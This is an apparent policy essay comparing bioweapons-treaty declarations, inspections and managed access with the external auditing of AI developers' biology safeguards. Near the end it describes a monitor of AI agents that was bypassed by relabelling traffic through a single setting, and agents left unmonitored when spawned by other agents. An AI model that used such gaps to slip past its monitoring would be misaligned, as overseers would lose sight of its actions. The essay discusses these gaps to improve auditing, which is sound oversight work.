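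The American and British governments had intelligence that suggested otherwise, and in April 1994 they raised their concerns privately with President F. W. de Klerk. The public learned much more in 1998, when scientists from the programme testified before South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. One document from the hearings listed items that Roodeplaat had supplied in 1989, including cigarettes and chocolates contaminated with anthrax, and bottles of cholera bacteria. A South African court acquitted Basson of criminal charges in 2002, but the scientists' testimony and the list are very hard to reconcile with a purely defensive programme.

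An official might have defended the declaration by arguing that Project Coast was not "offensive" in the military sense, because it made small quantities for killing individuals rather than building an arsenal. Article I of the treaty rules out that argument because it bans any quantity without a peaceful justification. Even so, the wording of a form can help someone give a misleading answer without lying outright.

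Nobody could have discovered Project Coast by studying South Africa's Form F. The evidence that contradicted the form came from intelligence services, and later from insiders and their documents. The form still had some value because it committed the government to a specific account that others could challenge. If South Africa had filed nothing, foreign diplomats could have asked what it had done, but they could not have accused it of misleading other members.

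### Whether the returns were meant to prove anything

Feakes told delegates that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". By "declarations" he meant the statements that states make under other treaties for inspectors to check. He added that CBMs were not designed to assess compliance, and most delegations accept this. On this view, critics who fault the returns for missing Project Coast are judging them by the wrong standard.

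The defence is partly fair, since a voluntary form without inspections was never likely to expose a government willing to lie. But CBMs were meant to reduce suspicion, and they can do that only if other governments read them and have some reason to believe them. Shearer and colleagues conclude that the measures have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. The system has therefore failed by its own standard, even if participation has improved.

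Governments also disagree about whether CBMs could become the first stage of a verification system. Switzerland suggested turning some of the forms into legally binding declarations, and Panama thought they could help show where inspectors should go. Other delegations replied that the present forms could not serve as a model. Iran and Russia stress that CBMs cannot replace a binding agreement on verification. This position lets them support transparency in principle while objecting to particular improvements.

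Russia wants to add a form on military biological work that states carry out in other countries, and calls the lack of one a serious gap. The proposal is aimed chiefly at the United States, whose support for laboratories in former Soviet republics Russia has repeatedly portrayed as weapons work. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 Russia was still pressing the Working Group to take existing proposals like this one into account. A form on overseas work could be useful whoever proposed it, but the dispute shows why states struggle even to update the questions on the forms.

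### Peer review and voluntary visits

Some governments have invited other countries to review more than the forms they submit. France proposed peer review in 2011 and tried it in Paris in 2013, when foreign experts examined how France carries out the treaty. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands followed with a joint exercise in 2015. In these reviews, officials explain their laws, export licences and laboratory controls to foreign counterparts, who ask questions and suggest improvements. Germany went further in 2016 by opening a military microbiology institute in Munich to foreign experts.

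The hardest test came in Georgia in 2018, after Russia accused the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi built with American money, of hiding weapons research. Georgia invited experts from other treaty members to visit that November. Specialists from more than a dozen countries toured the site, interviewed staff and found nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Russia declined its invitation and kept making the accusation.

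The visit gave open-minded governments much better evidence than a CBM return could have, because the visitors chose some of the questions and saw the laboratories for themselves. But it covered one building for two days, at a time the host chose. A government with something to hide could invite no one, or could invite its allies to a different building.

Members remain divided over these exercises. Supporters see them as a way to try out verification ideas without first negotiating a treaty, while opponents see a distraction from a binding agreement, and perhaps a substitute for one. In February 2026 delegates could not even agree to list the existing proposals in the Working Group's draft, according to CBW Events.

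Like the Georgian visit, METR's three weeks at Anthropic were at the host's invitation, but METR was there to attack the systems and not just to look at them. Such visits are good for finding weaknesses that a company wants to fix, although they are weaker evidence about companies that don't invite anyone.

### What AI developers declare

A frontier developer's safety framework sets out what level of model ability would trigger stronger protection and what that protection would be. California already requires large companies to publish one. A system card, sometimes called a model card, reports the results of tests on a particular model. Developers occasionally also publish a report on the safeguards themselves, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

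Anyone can read these documents, which makes them more open than most CBM returns. Journalists and researchers read them closely and often notice when a company changes or drops a commitment. But each company decides what to measure and how to present it. Meta published a refusal rate for Muse Spark, while the figure reported for the revised Fable classifier was an 85% fall in blocks. Readers can't tell from these figures which company's safeguards are harder to defeat.

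Developers have also published reports late or not at all. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. That may well have been correct, but OpenAI was deciding which of its own products needed a report, much as a government decides which of its laboratories to list on Form A.

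The larger problem is that these documents go out of date, as the original description of Fable 5's biology safeguards did within a couple of months. CBMs are even slower to reflect changes, because each return covers the previous calendar year. By the April deadline, information about January of that year is more than 14 months old. That delay may be tolerable for a vaccine plant, which takes years to build, but not for a safeguard setting that an engineer can change in minutes.

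### Grades for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that even a company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks on each criterion would score only 52%. Almost no company stated how much risk it would tolerate, specified when it would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for dangers it had not already thought of.

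The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reached a similar verdict that month. In its AI Safety Index, it graded eight companies on their wider safety conduct and gave none of them more than a C+.

Low scores do not prove that a company's safeguards are weak. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company with an excellent classifier and a vague framework would score badly. A company could also raise its score by rewriting the document without changing anything else. The scores depend on the choice of criteria too, and a standard borrowed from nuclear power or aviation rewards numerical risk estimates that nobody yet knows how to make reliably for AI misuse. The grades describe the frameworks as they stood before California's law took effect in January 2026.

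Grading is still more than anyone does officially for CBMs. It gives readers a common scale and shows a company which commitments are missing. An auditor can use the results to find vague promises before trying to test them. To learn whether a company keeps its promises, the auditor needs a different kind of document, with entries specific enough to be proved false.

### A declaration form for biosecurity safeguards

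A useful form could be quite short. The proposed form below focuses on the five testable claims set out earlier and the security of the model's weights. It separates public information from information only the auditor may see, because an entirely public form would have to omit the most important details. A few items should stay out of the declaration altogether.

| Field | Who sees it | How an auditor could check it |
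|---|---|---|
| Models covered, and every public route to them | Public | Send the same test requests down each route |
| Versions built for particular customers | Auditor only | Compare the list with contracts and computing records |
| General description of what the classifier blocks | Public | Compare it with the full rules |
| Full classifier rules and blocking threshold | Auditor only | Inspect the settings in use |
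| Date and direction of every change to them | Public | Read the change log and repeat a private set of requests |
| Number of customers with looser safeguards, and the criteria for vetting them | Public | Count the exempt accounts in the access system |
| Names and vetting files of those customers | Auditor only | Examine a random sample and contact the institutions |
| Shares of dangerous and harmless requests blocked | Public | Run requests that the developer has never seen |
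| Number of successful attacks, and the days taken to stop each one | Public after repair | Compare with researchers' reports and retry the attacks |
| Methods used in those attacks | Auditor only | Repeat a sample on an ordinary account |
| Places that hold the model's weights, and who can copy them | Auditor only | Compare with access logs and hardware inventories |
| The weights themselves | Withheld | Test the protections around them |
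| Users' names and identifiable conversations | Withheld | Check totals, and samples with identifying details removed |
| Requests that the last auditor made and the developer refused | Public, in general terms | Compare with the auditor's own list |

Publishing the direction of a change shows attackers when a classifier has become more permissive, but they could find this out by trying a few requests, and Anthropic announced its own change to Fable. Publishing the number of attacks that still work would be more dangerous because it would encourage people to look for them. The form therefore delays publication of that field until the developer has made a repair, though the auditor would see it immediately. The auditor-only fields need secure handling because the completed form would otherwise be a guide to defeating the safeguards.

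Several fields overlap on purpose, so that an auditor can compare them before running any tests and a developer that falsifies one must falsify the others to match. Suppose that a model answered 500 million requests in a month, according to the company's billing records. The classifier screened 470 million of them, according to its log, and another 10 million came from vetted customers with an exemption. The remaining 20 million requests, or 4%, reached the model without screening or an exemption. These figures are invented, but any large service keeps similar counts to charge customers and plan its computing capacity.

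Biological inspectors cannot do this sum because microbes multiply, but an auditor can apply the basic method of nuclear accountancy to model requests, which do not multiply. The developer would have to explain any discrepancy, though it would not prove cheating, since retries and double counting can also throw off the totals. Matching totals would not prove that the records are complete, because the developer keeps them all and a deployment left out of every log would not appear in the sum. They would also show only that requests reached the classifier, not that it made the right decisions.

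The developer should update the form within days of any significant change and confirm once a quarter that nothing else has changed. "Nothing new to declare" would be acceptable only with a matching change log. The person who signs should be senior enough to demand information from every department, an authority that many national officials who prepare CBMs lack. A safety researcher without that authority may get an incomplete list of special customers from the sales team and declare it in good faith.

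Even a careful auditor will sometimes miss a false entry that an employee would recognise at once. At Roodeplaat, the scientists knew what the laboratory had made long before the public did. Engineers and sales staff could read their company's claims in the public half of the form, and an engineer who knew of an undeclared route around the classifier could point to the false entry. Employees are more likely to report false entries where the law protects whistleblowers.

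## Industry's objections to inspections, and how they were tested

An inspector may notice things that a company would not have put in a declaration. In the 1990s the American drug industry fought to keep treaty inspectors out of its plants in all but the rarest cases. Its trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), supported the aims of the BWC and insisted that none of its members made weapons. It argued that inspections would hurt honest companies without catching governments that violated the treaty.

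### The drug companies' case

Woollett, a PhRMA official, wrote in *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (1998) that PhRMA's main worries were the loss of confidential business information, undeserved damage to companies' reputations, and expensive new regulations. Woollett wanted any inspection system to rest on due process and the presumption of innocence.

The industry opposed even mild inspections because it worried about its reputation. In July 1998 the presidents of PhRMA and two other trade associations wrote to the Clinton administration to oppose clarification visits, which would settle a question about a declaration without accusing anyone. Seachrist reported in *BioWorld Today* that the industry called such a visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection". It feared that a visited company would get the same bad press as if a government had accused it of making weapons. PhRMA also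 feared that a hostile state might request a visit as harassment, perhaps in retaliation for a challenge investigation on its own territory.

The industry also argued that routine visits would catch nobody, because inspectors would announce them well in advance and a violator could flush the equipment with bleach before they arrived. "No one can tell us why such inspections will be good," an industry source told Seachrist.

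PhRMA's own terms, which Tucker summarises from its white paper, would have allowed very few inspections:

- Inspectors could enter a site only for a challenge investigation, after a formal accusation.
- Three-quarters of the Executive Council would have to approve the investigation, on evidence that amounted to probable cause. On a council of 40, that means 30 votes.
- The inspected site would have the final say on what was secret.

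PhRMA assumed that nobody would find probable cause against a legitimate commercial plant, so its members could expect no inspections. The industry wanted the rare investigation to be fast, with a tribunal weighing the evidence without the suspect's knowledge and sending inspectors within hours. Dozens of governments would have struggled to keep such a case secret for that long, let alone agree on it.

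In *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, a 1998 briefing paper, Dando replied that the industry was judging an outdated proposal. He estimated that states would declare between 1,600 and 3,200 sites worldwide, and that inspectors might make about 80 visits a year to sites other than biodefence laboratories. At that rate, each country would receive one visit every two years, and an average site would wait 20 to 40 years for a visit. The draft protocol limited a random visit to 48 hours and a team of four or six people. The industry had complained that no company could guarantee the exact number of fermenters on its site on a given day, but the draft forms required mostly yes-or-no answers and size ranges. Dando's figures answer the objection about burden well, but they also imply weak deterrence, since a violator at a declared site could expect to wait decades for a visit too.

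The industry claimed that inspectors would see too little to find a weapons programme but enough to reveal a company's processes. Both could be true if a violator had time to clean up while an honest company had to keep running in full view. But an honest company gets the same warning and can cover a machine or lock up a file. Cleaning a plant also does not erase its purchase records. UN inspectors in Iraq audited plant records and found a shipment of 17 tons of bacterial growth medium that the government could not account for, which Tucker calls strong circumstantial evidence of large-scale production. However, they had that access because of a war, and no drug company would have agreed to it.

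### What a company could lose with one cell

Drug companies use living cells to make products such as human insulin. Engineers put a gene into a microbe and then adjust the strain until it produces the protein reliably and in quantity. The finished strain contains both the design and the machinery for making the protein, and it copies itself. Tucker cites a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the organism that makes human insulin.

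A visitor could carry such an organism out on a sleeve. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, Brown's presentation for the US Commerce Department, gives the weight of one *E. coli* bacterium as about a trillionth of a gram and its doubling time as 15 minutes. At that rate, and with enough food, one cell would become a gram of bacteria in ten hours. A visitor who left with the cell would already have the part that was hardest to make, unlike someone who memorised a chemical recipe and still had to build the plant.

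The $1 billion figure probably overstates what a thief would earn from a stolen cell. The thief would also need to know how to grow it and purify the product, would have to satisfy drug regulators, and would run into patents in many countries. But Congress took the danger seriously, and recognised in a 1999 law that "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment".

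Negotiators could easily address this risk by not letting inspectors take living samples. The 1998 draft allowed sampling only if the site offered it, and the site's own staff could do the work. It is harder to protect information that inspectors can see. Brown counts the arrangement of a production line as confidential, and inspectors cannot walk through a plant without seeing it.

### How managed access works

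For secrets of this kind, PhRMA and most negotiators turned to managed access, a set of rules from the CWC. The site may hide what is confidential, but it must offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. American chemical companies helped to write the original rules, and the BWC negotiators copied them almost word for word. In the draft that Dando describes, a visit would go roughly as follows:

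1. The inspectors and the host agree on what the team will do and how far it may go into each part of the site.
2. The host hides sensitive things that the inspectors do not need. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays of operating data.
3. If a whole area is sensitive, the host may let the inspectors choose a set number of rooms or documents instead of seeing them all. It may also limit their time or viewing angle or, in exceptional cases, the number of inspectors who go in, and it has to give its reasons for such limits.
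4. Where the inspectors cannot look, the host makes "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them by other means.
5. The host comments on the draft report and may ask for parts of it to stay confidential.

Suppose a company covers a fermenter because its fittings show how the company feeds its cells. The inspectors want to know whether the fermenter could be growing a dangerous pathogen. The company could show them purchase records for the growth medium, or the room's air filters and seals, which would look quite different if the staff needed protection from the fermenter's contents.

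Letting the inspectors choose the rooms makes even a partial inspection useful, because the host cannot prepare by cleaning only the rooms it expects to show. If a site has 20 rooms, forbidden work is hidden in one of them and the inspectors pick five at random, they have a 25% chance of entering that room. If the work takes up three rooms, the chance of entering at least one of them rises to 60%.

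The phrase "every reasonable effort" is the weak point, because the host judges what is reasonable and PhRMA wanted the site to make the final decision about what was secret. Some governments went further. Pakistan proposed zones that inspectors could not enter at all, and China and Russia also asked for tighter limits. These governments and the drug companies had very different reasons, but an inspector who is refused entry can't tell whether the site is protecting a trade secret or hiding a weapons laboratory.

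The CWC reduces the problem by setting many of the access rules in advance. Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, describes how these rules vary with the chemicals at a plant. Inspectors have automatic access to declared facilities that handle the most dangerous listed chemicals. At plants that make only unlisted chemicals, they may enter the site automatically, but managed access applies inside the plant. For the most dangerous chemicals, the treaty also requires a "facility agreement", a standing arrangement that guarantees inspectors essential access and limits the threat to the owner's secrets.

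### What the industry and its critics agreed in 2000

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group of scientists that campaigned for stronger inspections, spent part of the late 1990s arguing with PhRMA. In August 2000 people from both sides published a joint paper. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, supported yearly declarations, challenge investigations, and managed access for every kind of visit. They then proposed several protections for American law:

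- At private sites, the site manager would decide what inspectors could see, and the government would not.
- A company would help to prepare any declaration about its own plant, and the government could submit it only with the company's approval.
- Companies could comment on proposed inspectors before the government accepted them.
- Everyone on a visit would sign a confidentiality agreement with the usual commercial exceptions, such as for facts that were already public.

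FAS and PhRMA had agreed on how inspectors should behave once inside a facility, but they still disagreed about whether to allow visits without an accusation. FAS considered these visits essential, while PhRMA did not think their value outweighed the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

FAS conceded a lot by letting the site manager decide what inspectors could see. A manager who shows too much may lose a secret and perhaps a job, but faces no obvious penalty for showing too little. If the manager refused access, the United States would have to answer to other governments. Klotz and colleagues justified the arrangement partly by the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and partly by the manager's knowledge of what is confidential. That knowledge is a convincing reason to rely on the manager to identify secrets, but the manager is a poor judge of whether an inspector should be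 satisfied with what is offered in place of access.

### The chemical industry's different choice

American chemical companies also had trade secrets to protect, but they ended up campaigning for the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). In 1978 the American delegation to the CWC talks invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise it. The association helped shape the rules on managed access and confidentiality, and its member companies hosted trial inspections. The association later gave the treaty "unqualified support", which Tucker considers crucial to the Senate's approval.

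The drug industry had a different experience. PhRMA representatives met White House staff in September 1997 and demanded a negotiating position that would protect their secrets. The administration announced a position the following January without consulting them. In July 1998, the three associations wrote to ask the administration to withdraw its paper on clarification visits and offered to help draft a replacement. They heard nothing for six weeks, and then the American delegation submitted the paper in Geneva. An industry source described this to Seachrist as a major loss of trust.

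This treatment explains much of the anger, but probably not the whole disagreement. By 2000 PhRMA had worked closely with FAS and still rejected visits that were not prompted by an accusation. Its members also had more to lose than chemical companies did, because someone could grow a company's microbes from a trace carried out on a sleeve.

Chemical inspectors also need to learn less about a plant, since they can often count listed chemicals without learning how the company makes its products so cheaply. Biological inspectors have to judge whether a whole operation makes sense, so they need facts closer to those the company wants to hide. Will Carpenter, who represented the chemical industry in the CWC talks, put the difficulty of monitoring nuclear weapons at 1, chemical weapons at 10 to 100 and biological weapons at 100 to 1,000. He made the comparison while helping to plan biological inspections,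 according to CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), so he did not think the difficulty made such inspections hopeless. Better consultation might have won PhRMA's support for clarification visits with strict limits, but unqualified support seems less likely.

Frequent leaks of secrets by chemical inspectors would have given the drug companies a strong case. Brown, who ran the Commerce Department's treaty compliance division, defended the industry's objections several years after the CWC took effect, but his presentation cites no such leak. This is weak evidence that leaks were rare, because a company may not notice that it has lost a secret, or may prefer not to say so. The CWC's inspection organisation has had other security problems. Dutch officials caught Russian intelligence officers trying to hack its network in 2018, and internal documents from its investigation of an attack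 in Syria leaked the following year. Neither incident is known to have exposed a company's secrets, but both suggest that inspectors' files need as much protection as the plants they inspect.

### Russian inspectors at Pfizer

Foreign inspectors visited American drug company sites in 1994. The arrangement that allowed this began after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Moscow to open its laboratories. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who took part in the visits that followed, recounts them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

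In January 1991 a joint team visited four institutes of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme's civilian front. Negotiations over access had taken so long that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk they used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of plague laboratories and test chambers. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad officials said milling machines were for grinding salt.

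Russia, Britain and the United States formalised the visits in September 1992. Each could visit the others' non-military biological sites on 24 hours' notice, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. A further agreement in May 1993 added managed access, which Kelly says imposed significant limits on the investigations. Disputes over site boundaries were just as damaging. The team could not fully explore neighbouring or related facilities at three of the four Russian sites it visited in 1993 and 1994. The inspectors still found large production areas in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapon-filling lines. They left more certain that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but without a "smoking gun".

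The Russians demanded visits in return. In February 1994 they visited two Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana and Groton in Connecticut, with 48 hours' notice. The American government had built a plant at Vigo during the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill weapons with it, and the visitors found its ruins. Pfizer was so concerned about its secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit them. Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed the company's commercial interests. He was an inspector, though, and Pfizer knew better than he did what its secrets were. The dispute alarmed the rest of the American industry, and Kelly believed it contributed to the rejection of the Protocol in 2001.

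The following month the Russians visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped it prepare, and Kelly reports that it handled the requests comfortably and showed that it had done nothing forbidden. The contrast with Pfizer suggests that government help matters but doesn't prove it, because Evans had packaged a vaccine that someone else made and may have had less to hide from competitors.

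An earlier visit gives some support to the fear that inspections could damage companies' reputations. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, including old weapons plants that had stood idle since the United States gave up its programme in 1969. The team saw derelict filling lines and storage bunkers and claimed that the Americans had a mothballed weapons capability. A visitor with a political motive could make a similar claim about a company, whatever the company showed.

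The three-state visits ended without agreement. The sides held their last technical meeting in October 1994, and in 1996 a letter from the Russian foreign minister to his American counterpart went unanswered. Russia never let the inspectors into its military biological sites. The visits also cast doubt on the industry's hope for investigations within hours. The 24 hours' notice sometimes stretched to a weekend because a team announced a Monday visit on the Friday before.

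### Trial visits during the treaty talks

European governments tried out visits while the Ad Hoc Group was negotiating. The United Kingdom gave the group its *Report of a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility* (1998) in January of that year. Austria (1998) hosted an international trial of a random visit on August 10 and 11, within the draft's two-day limit. Later that month, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden submitted their *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (1998). Switzerland's *Report on a trial inspection based on a random visit* (1999) covered a vaccine plant. These trials took place at the kind of site PhRMA wanted to protect, so the host companies or institutes were evidently willing to take some risk. But most European governments already favoured random visits and had reason to choose cooperative hosts.

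The American government opposed random visits, and the account of its own trial reads like a defence of that position. The trial took place at a government-owned site, where the hosts had to give the visitors access while protecting confidential business information. Brown reports that the visitors picked up "limited proprietary information". When the hosts refused them access to an area, the visitors became more suspicious of what was happening there, even though the hosts had offered alternatives. The team also found it almost impossible to show that nobody had done, was doing or would do weapons work at the site.

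No inspection could meet that last standard, because a visit can't show what a site will do later. The finding about suspicion is more troubling for supporters of managed access, because an honest host followed the rules and ended up looking worse, as PhRMA had feared. The host's best protection is therefore to prepare a substitute that resolves the inspectors' question. The leak was also real, but Brown does not say whether "limited" means something like the make of a pump or the yield of a process. A test at a government site is also weak evidence of how carefully a private company would guard its own investment.

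### The law on trials and the veterans' plan

Congress tried to get better evidence through a 1999 law, the National Security and Corporate Fairness under the Biological Weapons Convention Act, which required the government to hold trial inspections at companies, government installations and universities, and then to analyse the benefits and risks. Congress wanted these trials both during and after the negotiations. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2004 that the Clinton and Bush administrations had both ignored the law. The United States had therefore rejected the Protocol partly to protect companies, without running the trials that would have shown how much protection they needed.

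CSIS brought together 14 specialists, most of them veterans of the drug and biotechnology industries, to design such trials. The group included former inspectors of Soviet and Iraqi sites, and Carpenter supplied the chemical industry's experience. They openly doubted the common view that nobody could verify the BWC, and proposed inspections lasting five days:

1. The inspectors tour the site, examine its collection of microbial strains and take a sample of a finished product.
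2. They read records that refer to one another, so that a false entry in one should conflict with another. The company may black out confidential data that has no bearing on the treaty.
3. They interview managers, and talk to staff in the laboratories and on the production line.
4. They cross-check the important facts and ask whether the site's work makes scientific, practical and financial sense.

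The inspectors would look for departures from normal industrial practice, so they would need to know the industry well. The veterans wanted a "dream team" of people from industry, academics with industrial experience and retired officials. Everyone would sign the host's confidentiality agreement. An observer from the company and an independent ombudsman would watch the whole trial and write their own evaluations. A representative of the chemical industry would also attend. Some of the first trials would be at manufacturing plants, where staff repeat the same process for every batch, so oddities stand out. Others would be at development sites, which the veterans expected to be harder to inspect because the work there is more complex.

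The plan contains a good answer to the complaint about cost. CSIS found 16 similarities between the proposed trials and the inspections that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already conducts at drug companies. Only the size of the visiting group and possibly the length of the visit would be more burdensome than in an FDA inspection. The comparison is less reassuring about secrecy, because FDA inspectors work for the American government and answer to American courts, while treaty inspectors might return to a country with a competing drug industry.

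The veterans believed that skilled inspectors could tell a legitimate plant from a disguised weapons plant. Their combined experience of more than 330 years in such plants gives that belief weight, but the trials still had to test it. Inspectors could find the two much harder to tell apart if companies blacked out the figures needed for cross-checks. The veterans also spoke as individuals, while PhRMA represented companies that would have to admit inspectors.

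Later visits have not settled whether a company can let in outsiders and keep its secrets. Lentzos (2016), in *Increasing transparency in biodefence*, describes a two-day visit that she and 20 government representatives made to a German military laboratory. Such visits can build trust between governments, but they do not test whether a company could protect its secrets.

### What AI developers ask for

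AI developers have been more receptive to auditors than PhRMA was to inspectors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use outside testers, and accepts that outsiders can find problems that a company's own staff miss. It calls attempts to break through safeguards "essential". It does not repeat the drug industry's complaint that inspectors would find nothing useful, or its fear of unfounded accusations. A company can reproduce a successful attack on a classifier, so the attack does not leave the vague suspicion that a locked door does at an inspected site.

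The Forum's reservations are about the terms of outside audits. The Forum says outsiders should get only the information they need, and companies should protect valuable property such as training data and model weights. Some tests may be impossible to repeat outside the company because they depend on its private techniques or infrastructure, and repeating a full set takes a lot of time and computing power. Detailed documents about safeguards could help an attacker. Few organisations can do the work well and securely, and without common standards their results are hard to compare. The Forum wants auditors to prove they can protect confidential information before they receive any, and it expects developers to choose when to bring auditors in and how deeply they look.

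Developers have since promised more outside scrutiny, in the White House accord and elsewhere, but none of these promises specifies who decides what the auditor may see.

A model's weights are an AI company's closest equivalent to a prized microbial strain. They take an enormous investment to produce, and a thief could use them without the regulatory approval that a drug made from a stolen strain would need. But an auditor can query a model for months without having a copy of it, much as a treaty inspector can examine a finished drug without taking the cells that made it. Developers can therefore protect the weights, their most valuable secret, and still allow a thorough test of the biology classifier.

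The trials are less reassuring about secrets that an auditor has to read. Visitors to the American site learned a little about the business in a short time, but an AI auditor might spend months with the classifier's rules, the list of exempt customers and the records of successful attacks. The confidentiality agreements and careful selection that the veterans proposed would help. According to Pearson, British officials argued in the treaty talks that companies preferred full-time professional inspectors because they posed less risk to commercial secrets. AI companies could reasonably ask for the same, although people in a small profession with few employers also move between auditors and competitors.

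The biological trials did not test the danger that an audit report would help someone cause harm. Drug companies worried about losing money and reputation, whereas a leaked method of getting past a classifier could endanger people unconnected with the company. The Frontier Model Forum is right to treat this as a separate reason for limiting what auditors receive. It is also right that qualified auditors are scarce, but that is a reason to train more of them, and the veterans' plan shows that former employees can be a good source.

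The American trial suggests that if an AI developer refuses to show its logs and offers a page of totals instead, the auditor may well become more suspicious of the logs. A sample chosen by the auditor, with users' details removed, would be a better substitute because the company could not know in advance which entries to alter. PhRMA's rule that the site has the final say would force the auditor to either accept the totals or abandon the audit.

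A developer could find out how much an audit leaks by rehearsing one. It could plant 20 invented secrets, some commercial and some resembling attack methods, in its documents and systems, and have an audit team work through a realistic assignment. An independent observer would count how many of the secrets appeared in the team's notes and draft report, and how many of the audit's questions the team answered. A second rehearsal with tighter access would show how much each restriction reduced leaks and how many more questions it left unanswered. The audits required by Illinois law begin in January 2028, so developers have about a year to try this first.

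## Giving auditors access without exposing secrets

An auditor can test part of a biology safeguard with an ordinary customer account, but needs much deeper access to the company to find out whether some unlisted customer bypasses the classifier. Deeper access puts more of the company's secrets at risk, and it can do the same to the auditor's. For example, if the auditor works on a company laptop, the company may see every test question. An access plan therefore has to protect both sides' secrets.

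The plan currently depends mostly on the developer. SecureBio reports that access for outside biology testers varies by company, and that companies themselves often define the scope of the tests.

### Queries from outside the company

The least intrusive method is to use the model as a customer would. The auditor can find out whether the public service answers dangerous requests, whether it blocks harmless ones, and whether this behavior changes from week to week. The company reveals only what its customers could discover, and outsiders can test any public frontier model this way. Most of the cost is paying for experts' time. If a biologist needs five minutes to grade an answer, grading 1,000 answers takes about 83 hours.

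The auditor's questions do leak, because they reach the developer's servers as readable text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that test questions may slip into later training data by accident, even with a contract and a promise to keep no logs. It cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models they examined. A classifier trained on the auditor's questions would block them next time without getting better at blocking anything else. The auditor must then either write new questions for every audit, which is expensive, or find a way to hide the questions from the developer.

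Developers sometimes also give evaluators a version of the model with its classifiers switched off, or a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse. Comparing either version with the public service shows how much protection the safeguards add. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on this comparison. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and other evaluators have tested such versions of frontier models.

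This access gives the evaluator the help that the safeguards are supposed to withhold, and anyone who steals the evaluator's password gets it too. Leaked access keys can stay valid for months. An evaluator with careless security could therefore become the easiest way past a developer's safeguards. The developer also has to keep a separate version of the model running, and the evaluator has to trust the developer's claim that this is the public model with only the safeguards removed.

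### Documents, reading rooms and interviews

An auditor can learn what a safeguard does on a particular day by querying it, but may need documents to learn how it has changed and why. Reading the classifier's change log, the incident reports and the company's own test results can show the auditor where to probe, and may reveal that a published figure came from tests that used weak attacks. Some of this has happened with frontier models. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies let it publish the results without needing their approval.

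Redaction protects secrets but lets the company choose what to omit. It is also slow, because lawyers and engineers have to go through every page. A shared document can also reach people neither side meant to see it. An American court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. To prevent the company from omitting whatever it liked, the auditor would have to write the instructions for such a summary and compare a few randomly chosen pages with the originals.

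In a supervised reading room, the auditor can read the original documents but cannot take them away. Charnock and colleagues give examples from other industries. In American patent cases, experts read the opposing side's source code on that side's secured computers and remove no copies. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In a biology audit, two people could spend a few days reading the classifier's complete rules and settings, and leave with only their notes and memories. The company could screen the notes for secrets, but it would also learn what the auditors are looking at and might be tempted to remove criticism.

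Interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down, such as an exemption that an engineer arranged for one customer over the phone. Staff can also show, step by step, what happens to a request after the classifier flags it. METR has interviewed at least one Anthropic employee about how the company stops models from cheating in training. Interviews mainly take up staff time, but leaks are harder to control, because an employee may mention an unrelated product or a worry that managers have not heard. Other employees will say less if a manager is in the room. Senior officials at Koltsovo contradicted their own technical staff, which gives auditors good reason to ask to see engineers alone.

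### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues (September 2026) combine these methods in what they call an embedded assessment. Evaluators usually work in the company's offices, with roughly the same access as an employee who does similar risk work. They test internal systems, question staff, read documents, and check each source against the others.

In three weeks working inside Anthropic, METR found two flaws in the company's monitoring of AI agents. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting relabelled the traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. The second flaw left some agents unmonitored when other agents had started them, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. A biology classifier that exempts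 vetted customers could have a similar flaw if a wrong label put an ordinary account in the exempt group, and an outsider might send thousands of requests without finding it.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven things to agree on in advance: what the evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, the legal terms, what they publish, and who hears about serious problems. They compare three options for the length of the stay. A fixed period is easy to plan but ends whether or not the evaluators have finished. A flexible period lasts until the evaluators have answered agreed questions, though the two sides may disagree about when that is. They favour a continuous presence, because monitoring systems change so often that findings soon go out of date.

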